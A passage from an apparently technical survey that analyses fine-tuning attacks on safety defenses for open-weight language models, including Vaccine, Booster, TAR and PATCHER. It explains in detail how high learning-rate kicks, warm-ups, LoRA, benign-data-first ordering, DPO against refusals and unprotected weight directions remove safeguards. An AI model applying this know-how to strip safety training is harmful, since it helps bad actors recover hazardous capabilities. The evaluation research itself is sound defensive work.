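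Booster, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, introduced, takes its disturbance from harmful data instead. As explained earlier, it simulates one harmful training step of length $\alpha$ and penalizes the resulting fall in harmful loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

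Training can make the bracket smaller by keeping harmful loss high after the simulated step, or by lowering it before the step, which leaves less to fall. The second evidently happens at least in part. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than a model with ordinary safety training. Its loss then fell much more slowly, and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning it was well above the ordinary model's. The researchers had also tried directly raising the loss after the step, but the model collapsed and answered every prompt by repeating a single word.

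### What the bound leaves open

Suppose that training against disturbances works perfectly, so that the safety loss stays below some threshold $\tau$ under every allowed change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_{\text{def}}+\delta)\le\tau$$

Two models can have the same safety loss for every change up to size $\rho$ but differ beyond it. For one, the loss stays low at any distance, while for the other it rises sharply just past $\rho$. The maximum above is the same for both because it includes no point beyond $\rho$, so training that minimizes it cannot favor the first model. Training might still produce the first model by luck, or because neural networks happen to behave similarly over longer distances.

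The real defenses fall short even of this ideal. Vaccine and VAA check only one disturbance at a time, chosen by a linear approximation, and only on their own safety examples. Another change of the same size could do more damage.

How quickly an attacker can get past the edge follows from the update rule. With plain gradient descent, the steps add up to

$$\theta_T-\theta_{\text{def}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,g_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\theta_T-\theta_{\text{def}}\| \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\|g_t\|$$

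where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. To leave a region of radius $\rho$ in weight space, the attacker needs the sum on the right to exceed $\rho$. (Vaccine's bound applies to hidden states, but since $\epsilon=\Delta Wx$, a large enough weight change exceeds that bound too.) A defender can make the gradients small near the released weights. With open weights, the attacker chooses both the learning rates $\eta_t$ and the number of steps $T$, and can raise either one.

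Small gradients may also be less of an obstacle than the formula suggests. Most of the experiments in this section use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If a defense shrinks every gradient by the same factor, AdamW's steps stay about the same size. Shrinking the harmful gradient should help the defense more when the data also contains many ordinary examples, because their gradients then dominate the update. Huang and colleagues tested Booster in this setting, with at most 20% harmful data, but an attacker with open weights can train on harmful data alone.

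Leaving the region doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, but an evaluator can measure the attack's progress against the region's bound. For Vaccine, the evaluator can use Huang, Hu and Liu's drift, which measures how far the hidden states have moved on the safety data, and compare it with $\rho$ during the attack. If the model turns harmful while the drift is still below $\rho$, training did not achieve the stability it aimed for. If the model turns harmful only after the drift exceeds $\rho$, training may have worked as intended, and the region was too small.

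### Why developers don't simply enlarge the region

The obvious fix is to train against larger disturbances. Huang and colleagues tried this with Vaccine by raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the share of harmful answers was 54.4% at the smallest value and 44.2% at the largest. In a related test, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of the prompts before any user had fine-tuned it, so at the largest value the attack may have had almost no effect. Raising $\rho$ also lowered accuracy on the user's own task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, from 94.4% to 89.0%.

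Booster tolerates a longer simulated step much less well. With the step switched off, 31.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful. A step of length 0.1, the default, reduced this to 8.3%, and one of length 0.01 to 4.7%. At larger lengths the share rose above 70%, far worse than with no defense. Huang and colleagues suggest that a step that is too long doesn't resemble real harmful training and can make the defense's own training unstable. The penalty also relies on the gradient at the starting point, which describes the loss less accurately farther from that point.

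Combining Vaccine with Booster helped little when fine-tuning used many examples. Huang and colleagues tested the combination with a smaller set of safety data and found that 68.7% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning on 2,500 examples, compared with 71.8% for Booster alone.

A protected region large enough for one model may be too small for another. Zloczower and colleagues repeated the fixed attacks from the defenses' original papers on three models, averaging over three runs each. The attack from Vaccine's paper hardly changed the share of harmful answers on Llama-2-7B (−0.002) or Qwen3-8B (+0.025), but raised it by 0.636 on Llama-3.1-8B. Booster's attack raised it by 0.10 to 0.34. VAA's raised it by 0.44 to 0.68, so VAA failed badly in these tests even without a defense-aware attack.

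Two of these reproductions call for caution. For Vaccine, Zloczower and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1, a value at which Vaccine's inventors had measured the same harm as at 0.01, so they may have tested a weaker version of the defense than its inventors would have recommended. For SAM-unlearning, they used a released model that its developers had trained to forget hazardous biology, and measured whether it complied with general harmful requests. Under a fixed attack, its harmful answers rose by 0.675, but its average score on four ordinary benchmarks also rose by 0.25. This suggests that the defended model was already impaired and that almost any fine-tuning would have repaired it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model regained its knowledge of hazardous biology.

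### A few large steps

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower et al.) describes KICK-SETTLE, an attack meant to move the weights out of the protected region quickly. The attacker trains on harmful data with the ordinary harmful loss, but starts with a brief "kick" at a learning rate far above normal. The learning rate then drops to its usual value and decays from there, so that the model can settle at weights with a low harmful loss. The only intended difference from an ordinary attack is the size of the steps.

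The kick, a very large training step, can just as well leave the model unable to write coherent text, and training on harmful answers alone may not restore the abilities it lost. Qi and colleagues broke TAR with the opposite change, making the first steps smaller.

Zloczower and colleagues report results for only one defense, SDD, which belongs to the self-destruction group and trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. KICK-SETTLE raised the share of harmful answers by between 0.639 and 0.709. That sounds decisive until one looks at what the fixed attack from SDD's own paper did in the same study:

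| Model defended with SDD | Change in harmful answers, fixed attack | Change in harmful answers, KICK-SETTLE | Change in capability, fixed attack | Change in capability, KICK-SETTLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.570 | +0.639 | −0.003 | −0.032 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.689 | +0.709 | +0.003 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.785 | +0.662 | −0.019 | −0.076 |

Capability here is the average score on four general benchmarks. The fixed attack had already broken SDD on all three models, and on Llama-3.1-8B it did so more thoroughly than KICK-SETTLE and with less damage to capability. On that model, the score on MMLU, one of the four benchmarks, fell by 0.115 after the kick. The comparison isn't clean, since the fixed attack used only 100 harmful examples and may have differed in other ways.

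Zloczower and colleagues take the result as confirmation that defenses control only a local region. The result is compatible with that view but doesn't test it, because an ordinary attack also left the region and SDD does not train against disturbances of a set size. A proper test would apply KICK-SETTLE to Vaccine, VAA or Booster in a setting where the fixed attack fails. Vaccine on Llama-2-7B would be a good choice.

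### Ordinary steps for longer

The evidence for simply continuing to train is better, and it comes from the defenders themselves. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on datasets of different sizes, always with 10% harmful examples and the same number of passes over the data. The number of training steps therefore grew with the size of the dataset, from 1,000 to 5,000. They scored the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts:

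| Examples in the dataset | Harmful answers, ordinary safety training | Harmful answers, Vaccine | Harmful answers, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

At 500 examples, the two defenses look equally good. By 2,500, Vaccine does little better than no defense, and half of the Booster model's answers are harmful. All three models still learned the user's task, with 92 to 95% accuracy at 2,500 examples, so the fine-tuning did not ruin them.

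The table also shows roughly how much each defense delayed the attack. Booster reached 33.6% at 2,000 examples, while the model with ordinary safety training reached 33.7% at 1,000, so in this part of the range Booster roughly doubled the training an attacker needed. Interpolating between rows in the same way gives an increase of between 10 and 25% for Vaccine. These figures are rough because the larger datasets also contained more distinct harmful examples, which could itself speed up an attack.

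The delay also depended on the task. When the ordinary examples were mathematics problems instead of sentences to classify, the Booster model reached 38.5% harmful answers at 2,000 examples. The model with ordinary safety training reached 23.2% at 1,000 and 41.6% at 1,500, so it probably passed 38.5% a little before 1,500. Booster made the attack only about 40% longer here.

Vaccine remained more effective against a weaker attack. In the original Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues used 5% harmful data, and Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training shrank only from 8.2 percentage points at 500 examples to 6.0 at 2,500. However, the model with ordinary safety training already gave harmful answers to about half the prompts at 500 examples, which left less room for a difference to develop.

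An evaluator who measures an attack's effect at only one point in training cannot distinguish a defense that blocks the attack from one that delays it. Zloczower and colleagues report harmful answers only before and after each attack, so readers can see whether a defense failed but not how long it held. To find that out, an evaluator has to measure harmfulness and capability at several points during training, on both the defended model and the undefended control.

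### Whether delay has value

A developer could accept all this and still argue that slowing an attacker down is worth something. The comparison with certified safes supports this argument, since a safe rated for fifteen minutes is useful when guards may arrive within that time. But once an attacker has downloaded a model, nobody can interrupt the attack, so only the cost of the extra training can stop it.

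That added time has been small so far. Zloczower and colleagues report that a LoRA attack on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters takes about one hour on a single GPU. Testing the resulting model took about nine hours, three to generate its answers and six to score them. If a defense doubles the length of the attack, as Booster did in the middle of Huang and colleagues' table, the attacker needs one more hour. Even a tenfold increase would bring the attack to only about ten hours. The attacker also has to run it only once, however many people then use the retrained model.

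Delay is more useful in a fine-tuning service, the setting Vaccine, VAA and Booster were designed for, because users cannot set off a kick and the provider can limit how long they train. If the provider in Huang and colleagues' experiment had accepted no more than 500 examples, Booster would have cut harmful answers from 13.6% to 3.8%. The limit would have to cover all of a user's training on the same model, or the user could split a long attack into several short ones. It would also restrict honest customers with large datasets. Huang and colleagues add that providers can more easily spot datasets with a high share of harmful examples. Spotting them matters for Vaccine because its advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 9.8 percentage points at 5% harmful data to 3.4 points at 20%.

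If a developer claims that a defense buys time, an evaluator can check the claim by comparing the shortest successful attacks on the defended model and the undefended control:

$$D = \frac{\min_{a} T_{\text{def}}(a)}{\min_{a} T_{\text{control}}(a)}$$

Here $T(a)$ is the number of steps that attack $a$ needs to meet the joint success condition, and the minimum covers every attack in the budget. If $D$ is 2, the fastest attack on the defended model needs twice as many steps as the fastest attack on the undefended model. The evaluator should take the minimum separately for each model, because a defense may slow training at one learning rate and hardly affect it at another. Comparing step counts is fair only when the steps take about the same computing time. Otherwise the evaluator should compare total computing time, including time spent on failed attempts.

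## Departing from the attack the defender simulated

Booster prepares a model for a single harmful training step. Other simulated-attack defenses imitate dozens or hundreds of steps, so an attacker who only trains for longer may still be doing what the defender prepared for. But the defender must choose which data, loss and method of taking steps to simulate, and the attacker can choose others. Most of the evidence concerns TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), because both its developers and outside researchers have published detailed tests of it.

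### Training against a future training run

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted to publish a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but is so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. They assumed an adversary who searches a set of training procedures and keeps the one that works best. The defender aims to make even this procedure require a great deal of data or computing time.

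Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), turns an existing technique around. Meta-learning usually looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks in a few steps. MLAC looks for starting weights from which it learns a harmful task badly. In simplified form, it trains on

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_k=\theta_{k-1}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{k-1}), \qquad \theta_0=\theta$$

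The $K$ steps of the simulated attack form an inner loop. After each one, the outer loop changes the released weights $\theta$ so that the next attack will go worse. (Despite the paper's title, the aim is to block the harmful task, not to ruin the whole model, which makes MLAC an anchoring defense.)

Henderson and colleagues tried this on a small BERT-style language model. MLAC largely prevented them from retraining the model to identify people's gender, and the model could still classify people's professions. Simpler adversarial losses without meta-learning gave little protection. The experiment supports simulating the attack, but only for a small model and one narrow task.

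### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first pushed the model's hidden states on hazardous text toward random vectors. This alone lowered accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions to 27.3%, close to chance, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage is meant to make the low score last. Each outer update has three parts:

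1. Starting from the current weights, the defender picks a simulated attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At points along that run, the defender computes the gradient that would make the model less certain about separate hazardous text.
3. The defender goes back to the starting weights and applies those gradients, together with one that preserves the model's behavior on permitted data.

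Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times. Part three involves a shortcut. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent, the exact gradient for the starting weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_K)=\left[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(I-\eta H_k\right)\right]\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_K)$$

where $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. The bracket describes how a change in the starting weights would alter the attacker's whole path. For a model with billions of weights it is too expensive to compute, so TAR leaves it out and applies the gradient from the attacked weights directly.

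TAR also replaces MLAC's objective. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained their model to raise the attacker's loss, the loss became enormous for the first few simulated steps and stayed low afterwards. An attacker would only have to continue past the bad start. They therefore maximized entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{v=1}^{V}p_v\log p_v\ \le\ \log V$$

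Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. The prediction error is then $\log V$ whatever the right token is, or roughly 11.8 for Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Because entropy has a maximum, an extreme value at one step cannot make up for low values at the others. That is probably partly why the new objective worked better, but it is not the full explanation, since the researchers had also capped the loss in their comparison. With entropy, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every one of the 64 steps.

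Averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model scored 35.2% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 61.3% for the best of the four alternative defenses and 70.5% for the undefended model. The TAR versions for chemical and cyber weapons stayed within four points of chance. A version meant to preserve refusals did less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often against it (31.4%) than against the ordinary model (14.7%).

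### What the simulation leaves out

All six simulated attackers in the biology version used the same optimizer, the same number of steps and the same loss. They differed only in their data and in which of two learning rates they used. This is a tiny sample of the procedures available to the adversary whom Henderson and colleagues had described. The later tests changed these choices:

| Choice | In TAR's simulated attacks | What testers changed | What happened |
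|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 64 steps | 500 to 1,000 steps | TAR's developers found stable protection at 500; results varied at 1,000 |
| First steps | Full size from the beginning | A longer learning-rate warm-up | The score recovered reliably |
| Weights trained | All of them | LoRA | The score largely recovered |
| Data | Hazardous text, sometimes after permitted text | Permitted text only | The score largely recovered |
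| Order of examples | Orders that the first tests accidentally reused | New orders | The best of five runs exceeded 60% |

TAR's protection extends to attacks much longer than those it simulated in training. In one of Tamirisa and colleagues' runs, the attacker's loss was still above 7 after 1,000 steps, more than fifteen times the simulated length. The same attack succeeded within 20 steps against another defense, LLMU.

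LoRA got around TAR even in the developers' own tests. They attribute this to the narrow range of simulated attackers, none of which used LoRA. LoRA's addition to the weights, $BA$, starts at zero because $B$ does, which suggests a more specific reason. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full matrix, then

$$\nabla_A\mathcal{L}=B^{\top}G=0 \quad\text{at the first step}$$

so only $B$ moves at first, and the product $BA$ starts very small. LoRA therefore begins gently even without a warm-up. That could be how it avoids the trouble that, as described below, full fine-tuning runs into with TAR, but confirming it would take a measurement of the first few updates under both methods.

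### The same attacks with new seeds

Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the developers' own attacks with the official model and code, running each five times with different random seeds. In the original results, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score only to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

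An attacker needs only one successful run. If an attack succeeds one time in five, the probability that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. Switching from TAR's custom training program to a widely used public one also made the attacks more stable and generally more successful. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) tested TAR separately and also found that an identical attack succeeded from some random initializations and failed from others. TAR still resisted tampering better than models without safeguards.

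TAR's developers later traced part of the problem to a fault in the software that shuffles the training examples. The software had used a default seed instead of the ones they set, so the test attackers, which were meant to be new, received the data in orders that the simulated attackers had already used. After fixing the fault, the developers saw the same variation at 1,000 steps as Qi and colleagues had.

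### From the early spike to a gentler start

Repeated runs showed that TAR failed in some runs but did not explain why it held in the others. Qi and colleagues suspected that exploding gradients in the first few steps caused oversized updates that ruined the model, and they made recovery reliable by lengthening the learning-rate warm-up.

That explanation needs a refinement, because these attacks used AdamW, which rescales the gradients. A gradient that is a hundred times larger therefore doesn't produce a step a hundred times longer. The trouble may lie in how sharply the loss curves near the released weights. For a step of length $s$ straight down the gradient $g$, the loss changes by approximately

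$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx -s\,\|g\|+\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,s^2$$

where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. The loss falls only if $s<2\|g\|/c$. Where the curvature is high, a step of perfectly ordinary length overshoots and lands somewhere worse, possibly with a much larger gradient. A warm-up shortens the first steps directly, so it should help whether the updates were unusually large or only too large for that spot.

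Something similar happened during TAR's development. Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy because their earlier objective made the loss explode in the first few steps but did not hinder the attacker after that. The entropy objective fixed this in the simulated attacks, but the loss still exploded early in the real ones. They had also plotted an attack of their own, in which entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, and took this as evidence that the objective was working as intended. But a model wrecked by the first few updates would probably be very uncertain too, so high entropy alone is not enough to show that the objective was working.

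General capability is more informative, and here the developers' results support Qi and colleagues. Tamirisa and colleagues report that wherever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, accuracy on permitted subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's usefulness is the attacker's problem. But it suggests that TAR, which they designed as an anchoring defense, often works more like a self-destruction defense. Attacks failed at least partly because they ruined the model, so TAR gives much less protection against an attacker who avoids ruining it.

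A model that answers most of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly has clearly kept some general ability, but choosing among four options doesn't establish that it can write useful text on the same subjects. The evaluator would have to test the full joint success condition to establish that.

### Harmless data before harmful data

Benign warm-up also starts gently, but through the order of the data: the attacker trains on harmless data first and harmful data later. The step size can stay constant throughout. When the harmful phase begins, the weights have already moved away from the point where the defender built in the protection.

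TAR's developers came across the threat themselves. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, attacks that combined permitted and hazardous data broke earlier versions of TAR, so they added a simulated attacker that trains on permitted text first and switches to hazardous text, on average, about two-thirds of the way through. Their list of test attacks on the biology version has shrunk from 28 in the first release to 26 in the revised paper. Two of the 26 combine permitted and hazardous data in sequence:

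| Biology version of TAR | WMDP-Bio after the two sequential attacks | WMDP-Bio after all 26 attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sequential attacker in training | 58.7% | 44.9% |
| With the sequential attacker in training | 29.7% | 35.2% |

It is unclear, however, whether these two attacks use benign warm-up. Tamirisa and colleagues describe them as training on permitted data and then on hazardous data when reporting the scores. But when describing the test settings, they write that they reversed the order, using hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and permitted text for the rest. If the second description is right, TAR's training included benign warm-up, but these scores measure its resistance to attacks that start with hazardous data.

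The two orders could succeed for different reasons. Starting with harmless data may move the model out of the region where harmful training is unstable. If the harmless data comes last, it may repair a model that hazardous training has damaged, making its knowledge usable again. An evaluator should run both orders and record accuracy when the data switches as well as at the end.

Whichever order the tests used, the table shows that preparing a simulated-attack defense for one more kind of attack helped against many others. Even without the two sequential attacks, the average for the other 24 fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%. But the developers could add this kind of attack only because they had discovered it before release.

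### Harmless data alone

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the TAR model on permitted text alone, with the gentler warm-up, and the WMDP-Bio score again largely recovered. They argue that if TAR had really removed the hazardous knowledge, training on text without it could not have brought it back, so the model must have kept it in some form that ordinary questions no longer elicited. They report a similar recovery for RepNoise, and note that Łucki and colleagues found much the same in other unlearning methods at around the same time.

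The argument depends on how unrelated the permitted text was. It came from a collection of biology documents assembled for TAR. Another language model sorted the collection, putting documents about cellular biology in the hazardous set and the rest in the permitted set. Some relevant passages may have ended up in the permitted set, and general biology might also help with some of the questions. A short training run on such material seems unlikely to teach a model most of what it needs for an expert-level test, so recovery of existing knowledge remains the better explanation. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the data contributed something.

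Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on economics texts, a more distant subject. Its score on economics questions improved by 5 percentage points, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This run used different data from Qi and colleagues' and a tenth of their learning rate, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other. Fine-tuning on the economics texts at the higher rate, or on the biology texts at the lower one, would show which difference mattered.

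The simulation for the biology version of TAR, which Qi and colleagues tested, also left out attackers who used only permitted data, although the chemical and cyber versions trained against such attackers.

An attack with harmless data may succeed partly because the TAR model is already so damaged. Qi and colleagues found that its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, had dropped from 74.4% to less than 5%, and that it answered many questions with nonsense. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, its accuracy fell by only about ten points. A model that struggles to answer coherently could score badly on hazardous questions while still having the knowledge, and almost any sensible training might then raise its score. To check for this, the evaluator can track unrelated abilities during the harmless training. If mathematics recovers along with hazardous biology,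 the low score was at least partly due to general damage.

### The corrected model and the 500-step claim

Qi and colleagues had also found a weakness that involved no training. The first public TAR model answered about 25% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly under the standard procedure, but more than 45% when they put the questions into Llama-3's usual chat format and read the answers from the model's full replies.

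The developers traced the cause to their permitted data, which contained a lot of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress. They cleaned the data, trained new models with the same method and settings, and released a corrected version. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat format no longer raised its score. They also used this version in their repeated runs and in the experiments with warm-up and permitted data, so the contamination cannot explain those results.

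The correction further degraded the model's answers to harmless questions. Qi and colleagues asked 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and used a separate model, GPT-2, to measure how improbable the answers were. This measure, called perplexity, was 3.8 for the original Llama model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one, which often answered simple biology questions with gibberish. The corrected model also complied with 18.8% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions outside its protected subject, compared with 4.3% for the original.

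Tamirisa and colleagues reply that TAR's protection is consistent over a shorter period. In five runs with different data orders, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for 500 steps and became variable only after that. They observed the same for nearly all their attacks. The revised paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas the first version claimed up to 5,000.

This claim is compatible with the repeated runs, which lasted 1,000 steps, and is clearer than the original, but it is modest. The developers assume that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost. Most realistic attackers have budgets between 500 steps and that limit, and another 500 steps would cost them very little. Even the 500-step claim may depend on the learning rate. In the experiments by Rosati and colleagues described earlier, TAR failed well before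 500 steps once the attacker raised the learning rate. They used a different base model, so their result doesn't directly refute the developers' claim.

### Scaling up the simulation

If TAR fails because its simulated attacks are too short, the defender can try longer ones. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. Versions trained with more simulated steps had a higher plateau that lasted longer. But TAR runs a new simulated attack for every outer update, so the compute it needs grows with the length of the simulated attack.

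PATCHER, the defense from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, reduces this cost by using each simulated attack many times. The defender trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta=\theta_{\text{att}}-\theta$. For the next 1,000 updates, the defender adds this same change to the current weights and trains the model to refuse both with and without it:

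$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)$$

The cycle then repeats with a new attack. TAR simulates 64 steps for each update, whereas PATCHER simulates 0.3 on average. In the developers' comparison, training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

They also analyze how much a mismatch between the simulated and the real attack matters. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the defender's gradient, compared with the gradient that would best prepare the model for the real attack. If the real attack lasts $T$ steps and the simulated one is $d$ steps shorter, then for a small learning rate $\eta$, approximately,

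$$\sigma\ \lesssim\ \eta\,M_-\,T\;+\;\eta\,G\,M_+\,d$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how fast the attacker's and the defender's gradients can change, and $G$ limits the ratio of their sizes. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second term. The first term remains even when the lengths match, because PATCHER takes the same shortcut as TAR. The proof assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with the same data, loss and learning rate as the simulation. It therefore supports longer simulations but gives no assurance against an attacker who changes anything other than the length.

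The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and attacks of 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. PATCHER's simulated attackers had trained on harmful examples from BeaverTails. When the real attack also used BeaverTails, though not the same examples, PATCHER did very well. With harmful data from other sources, its advantage shrank:

| Source of harmful data | AdvBench, ordinary safety training | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary safety training | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
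|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% | 58.6% | 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 57.3% |

The figures are the share of test prompts that the attacked model answered harmfully. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are both sets of harmful prompts. With Toxic-DPO, PATCHER's advantage on AdvBench was less than five points, so a developer who quoted only the first row would greatly overstate the protection.

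The advantage also depends on who judges the answers. In the first row, averaged over three sets of prompts, about 51% of answers were harmful after the attack with ordinary safety training, and 21% with PATCHER. When four other language models judged the results of the same attack, the average gap was only 3 to 6 points. PATCHER still did better every time, and a student who labeled a sample by hand found about as many harmful answers as the main judge. So PATCHER probably helps, but it is hard to say how much.

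PATCHER's developers also tested departures from their own simulation:

- **Training settings.** A moderately higher learning rate weakened the defense, while a much higher one weakened it less. The optimizer mattered a great deal. The overall share of harmful answers was 4.0% with Muon and 44.9% with RMSProp, a relative of AdamW.
- **The loss.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making one more likely and the other less likely. With harmful answers as the preferred ones and refusals as the others, it raised the share of harmful answers above 40%.
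- **The order of the data.** Harmless data followed by harmful data did more damage than the reverse, but PATCHER still had fewer harmful answers than the other defenses under both orders. This is a direct test of benign warm-up, which TAR's published results may not include.
- **LoRA.** At the standard learning rate, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training. At a higher one, more than 60% of its answers were harmful, though the other defenses did worse still.

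The developers investigated the DPO result much as Qi and colleagues had investigated TAR, by tracking the probability of refusals and of harmful answers during the attack. After about 500 steps, refusals had become far less likely, which hadn't happened when the attacker trained only on harmful answers. PATCHER had trained the model to keep refusing while an attacker taught it harmful answers, but DPO trains the model directly against refusing. The developers suggest simulating several losses together, but they don't report how a model trained that way would fare against an attack that the simulation leaves out.

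## Working around protected layers and directions

Simulated-attack defenses depend on the path an attacker takes through weight space, while others target specific parts of the model by protecting certain directions in weight space or scrambling the layers that process harmful text. An attacker can try to get around this second group by changing the model along unprotected directions or in other layers, or by repairing the scrambled layers.

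Developers have some reason to protect specific parts of a model. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, cites experiments by Wei and colleagues in which safety depended on a small proportion of a model's weights. If that is right, a protected subspace (a set of directions that a defense freezes, strengthens or projects updates away from) could be small enough to leave honest users many other directions for fine-tuning, but attackers could use those directions too.

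### Splitting an update into a blocked and a free part

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $Wx$. Suppose a defense protects $k$ output directions, and let $U_k$ be a matrix whose columns are those directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. Any update then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta W = P\,\Delta W + (I-P)\,\Delta W, \qquad P = U_kU_k^{\top}$$

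The first part changes the output only within the protected directions, and the second part changes it only outside them. A defense that discards the first part does not restrict the second.

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Removing 32 output directions blocks $32\times4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ of the update's 16,777,216 dimensions, or about 0.8%. Protecting 32 input directions as well would raise the blocked share to about 1.6%. LoRA fits easily into what remains, because

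$$(I-P)BA = \big[(I-P)B\big]A$$

is itself a LoRA update of the same rank or lower. At rank 8, it needs at most 8 of the 4,064 free output directions.

This makes the protection look negligible, but some directions matter more than others. Let $G$ be the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to $W$, and let $b=\|PG\|^2/\|G\|^2$ be the share of it that lies in the protected directions. A small gradient step within the free part lowers the harmful loss by about

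$$\eta\,\|(I-P)G\|^2 = \eta\,(1-b)\,\|G\|^2$$

If the 32 directions hold 0.8% of the gradient, the attacker's first step keeps 99.2% of its progress. If they hold 90%, it keeps only 10%, although the defense blocks the same number of dimensions. The share can also change during training, so an evaluator should measure it throughout the attack.

Even a large share may not protect the model, because other matrices can compensate. Consider two layers with nothing between them, so that the output is $W_2W_1x$. Suppose the attacker wants to add a change $E$ to $W_1$, and the defense blocks all of it. If $W_1$ is invertible, a change to $W_2$ has exactly the same effect:

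$$\left(W_2+W_2EW_1^{-1}\right)W_1 = W_2\,(W_1+E)$$

Real models apply nonlinear functions between layers, so the compensation would be only approximate. A defender could protect directions in every matrix, but that would also restrict honest users more.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

A protected subspace works best if harmful training needs directions that useful training doesn't. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and compared the two updates.

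For both the mathematical and the harmful updates, the share of the update's squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions. If this also holds for very small subspaces, 32 of 4,096 directions would contain about 0.8% of a finished update's squared size, so in this case the number of directions would be a good guide to the share they contain.

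It is a poorer guide to effect. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the harmful update inside the strongest directions, the model became more harmful than with an equally large random part. But doing the same with the math update also made it more effective, so any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on behavior.

Keeping the strongest directions of a harmful update can be only modestly more effective than keeping random ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, the full update raised a harmfulness rating from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping three quarters of the directions gave a rating of 3.66 for the strongest ones and about 3.55 for random ones. Keeping 1% gave only 2.83.

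In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate with less loss of accuracy, so it would have been the better choice for a provider.

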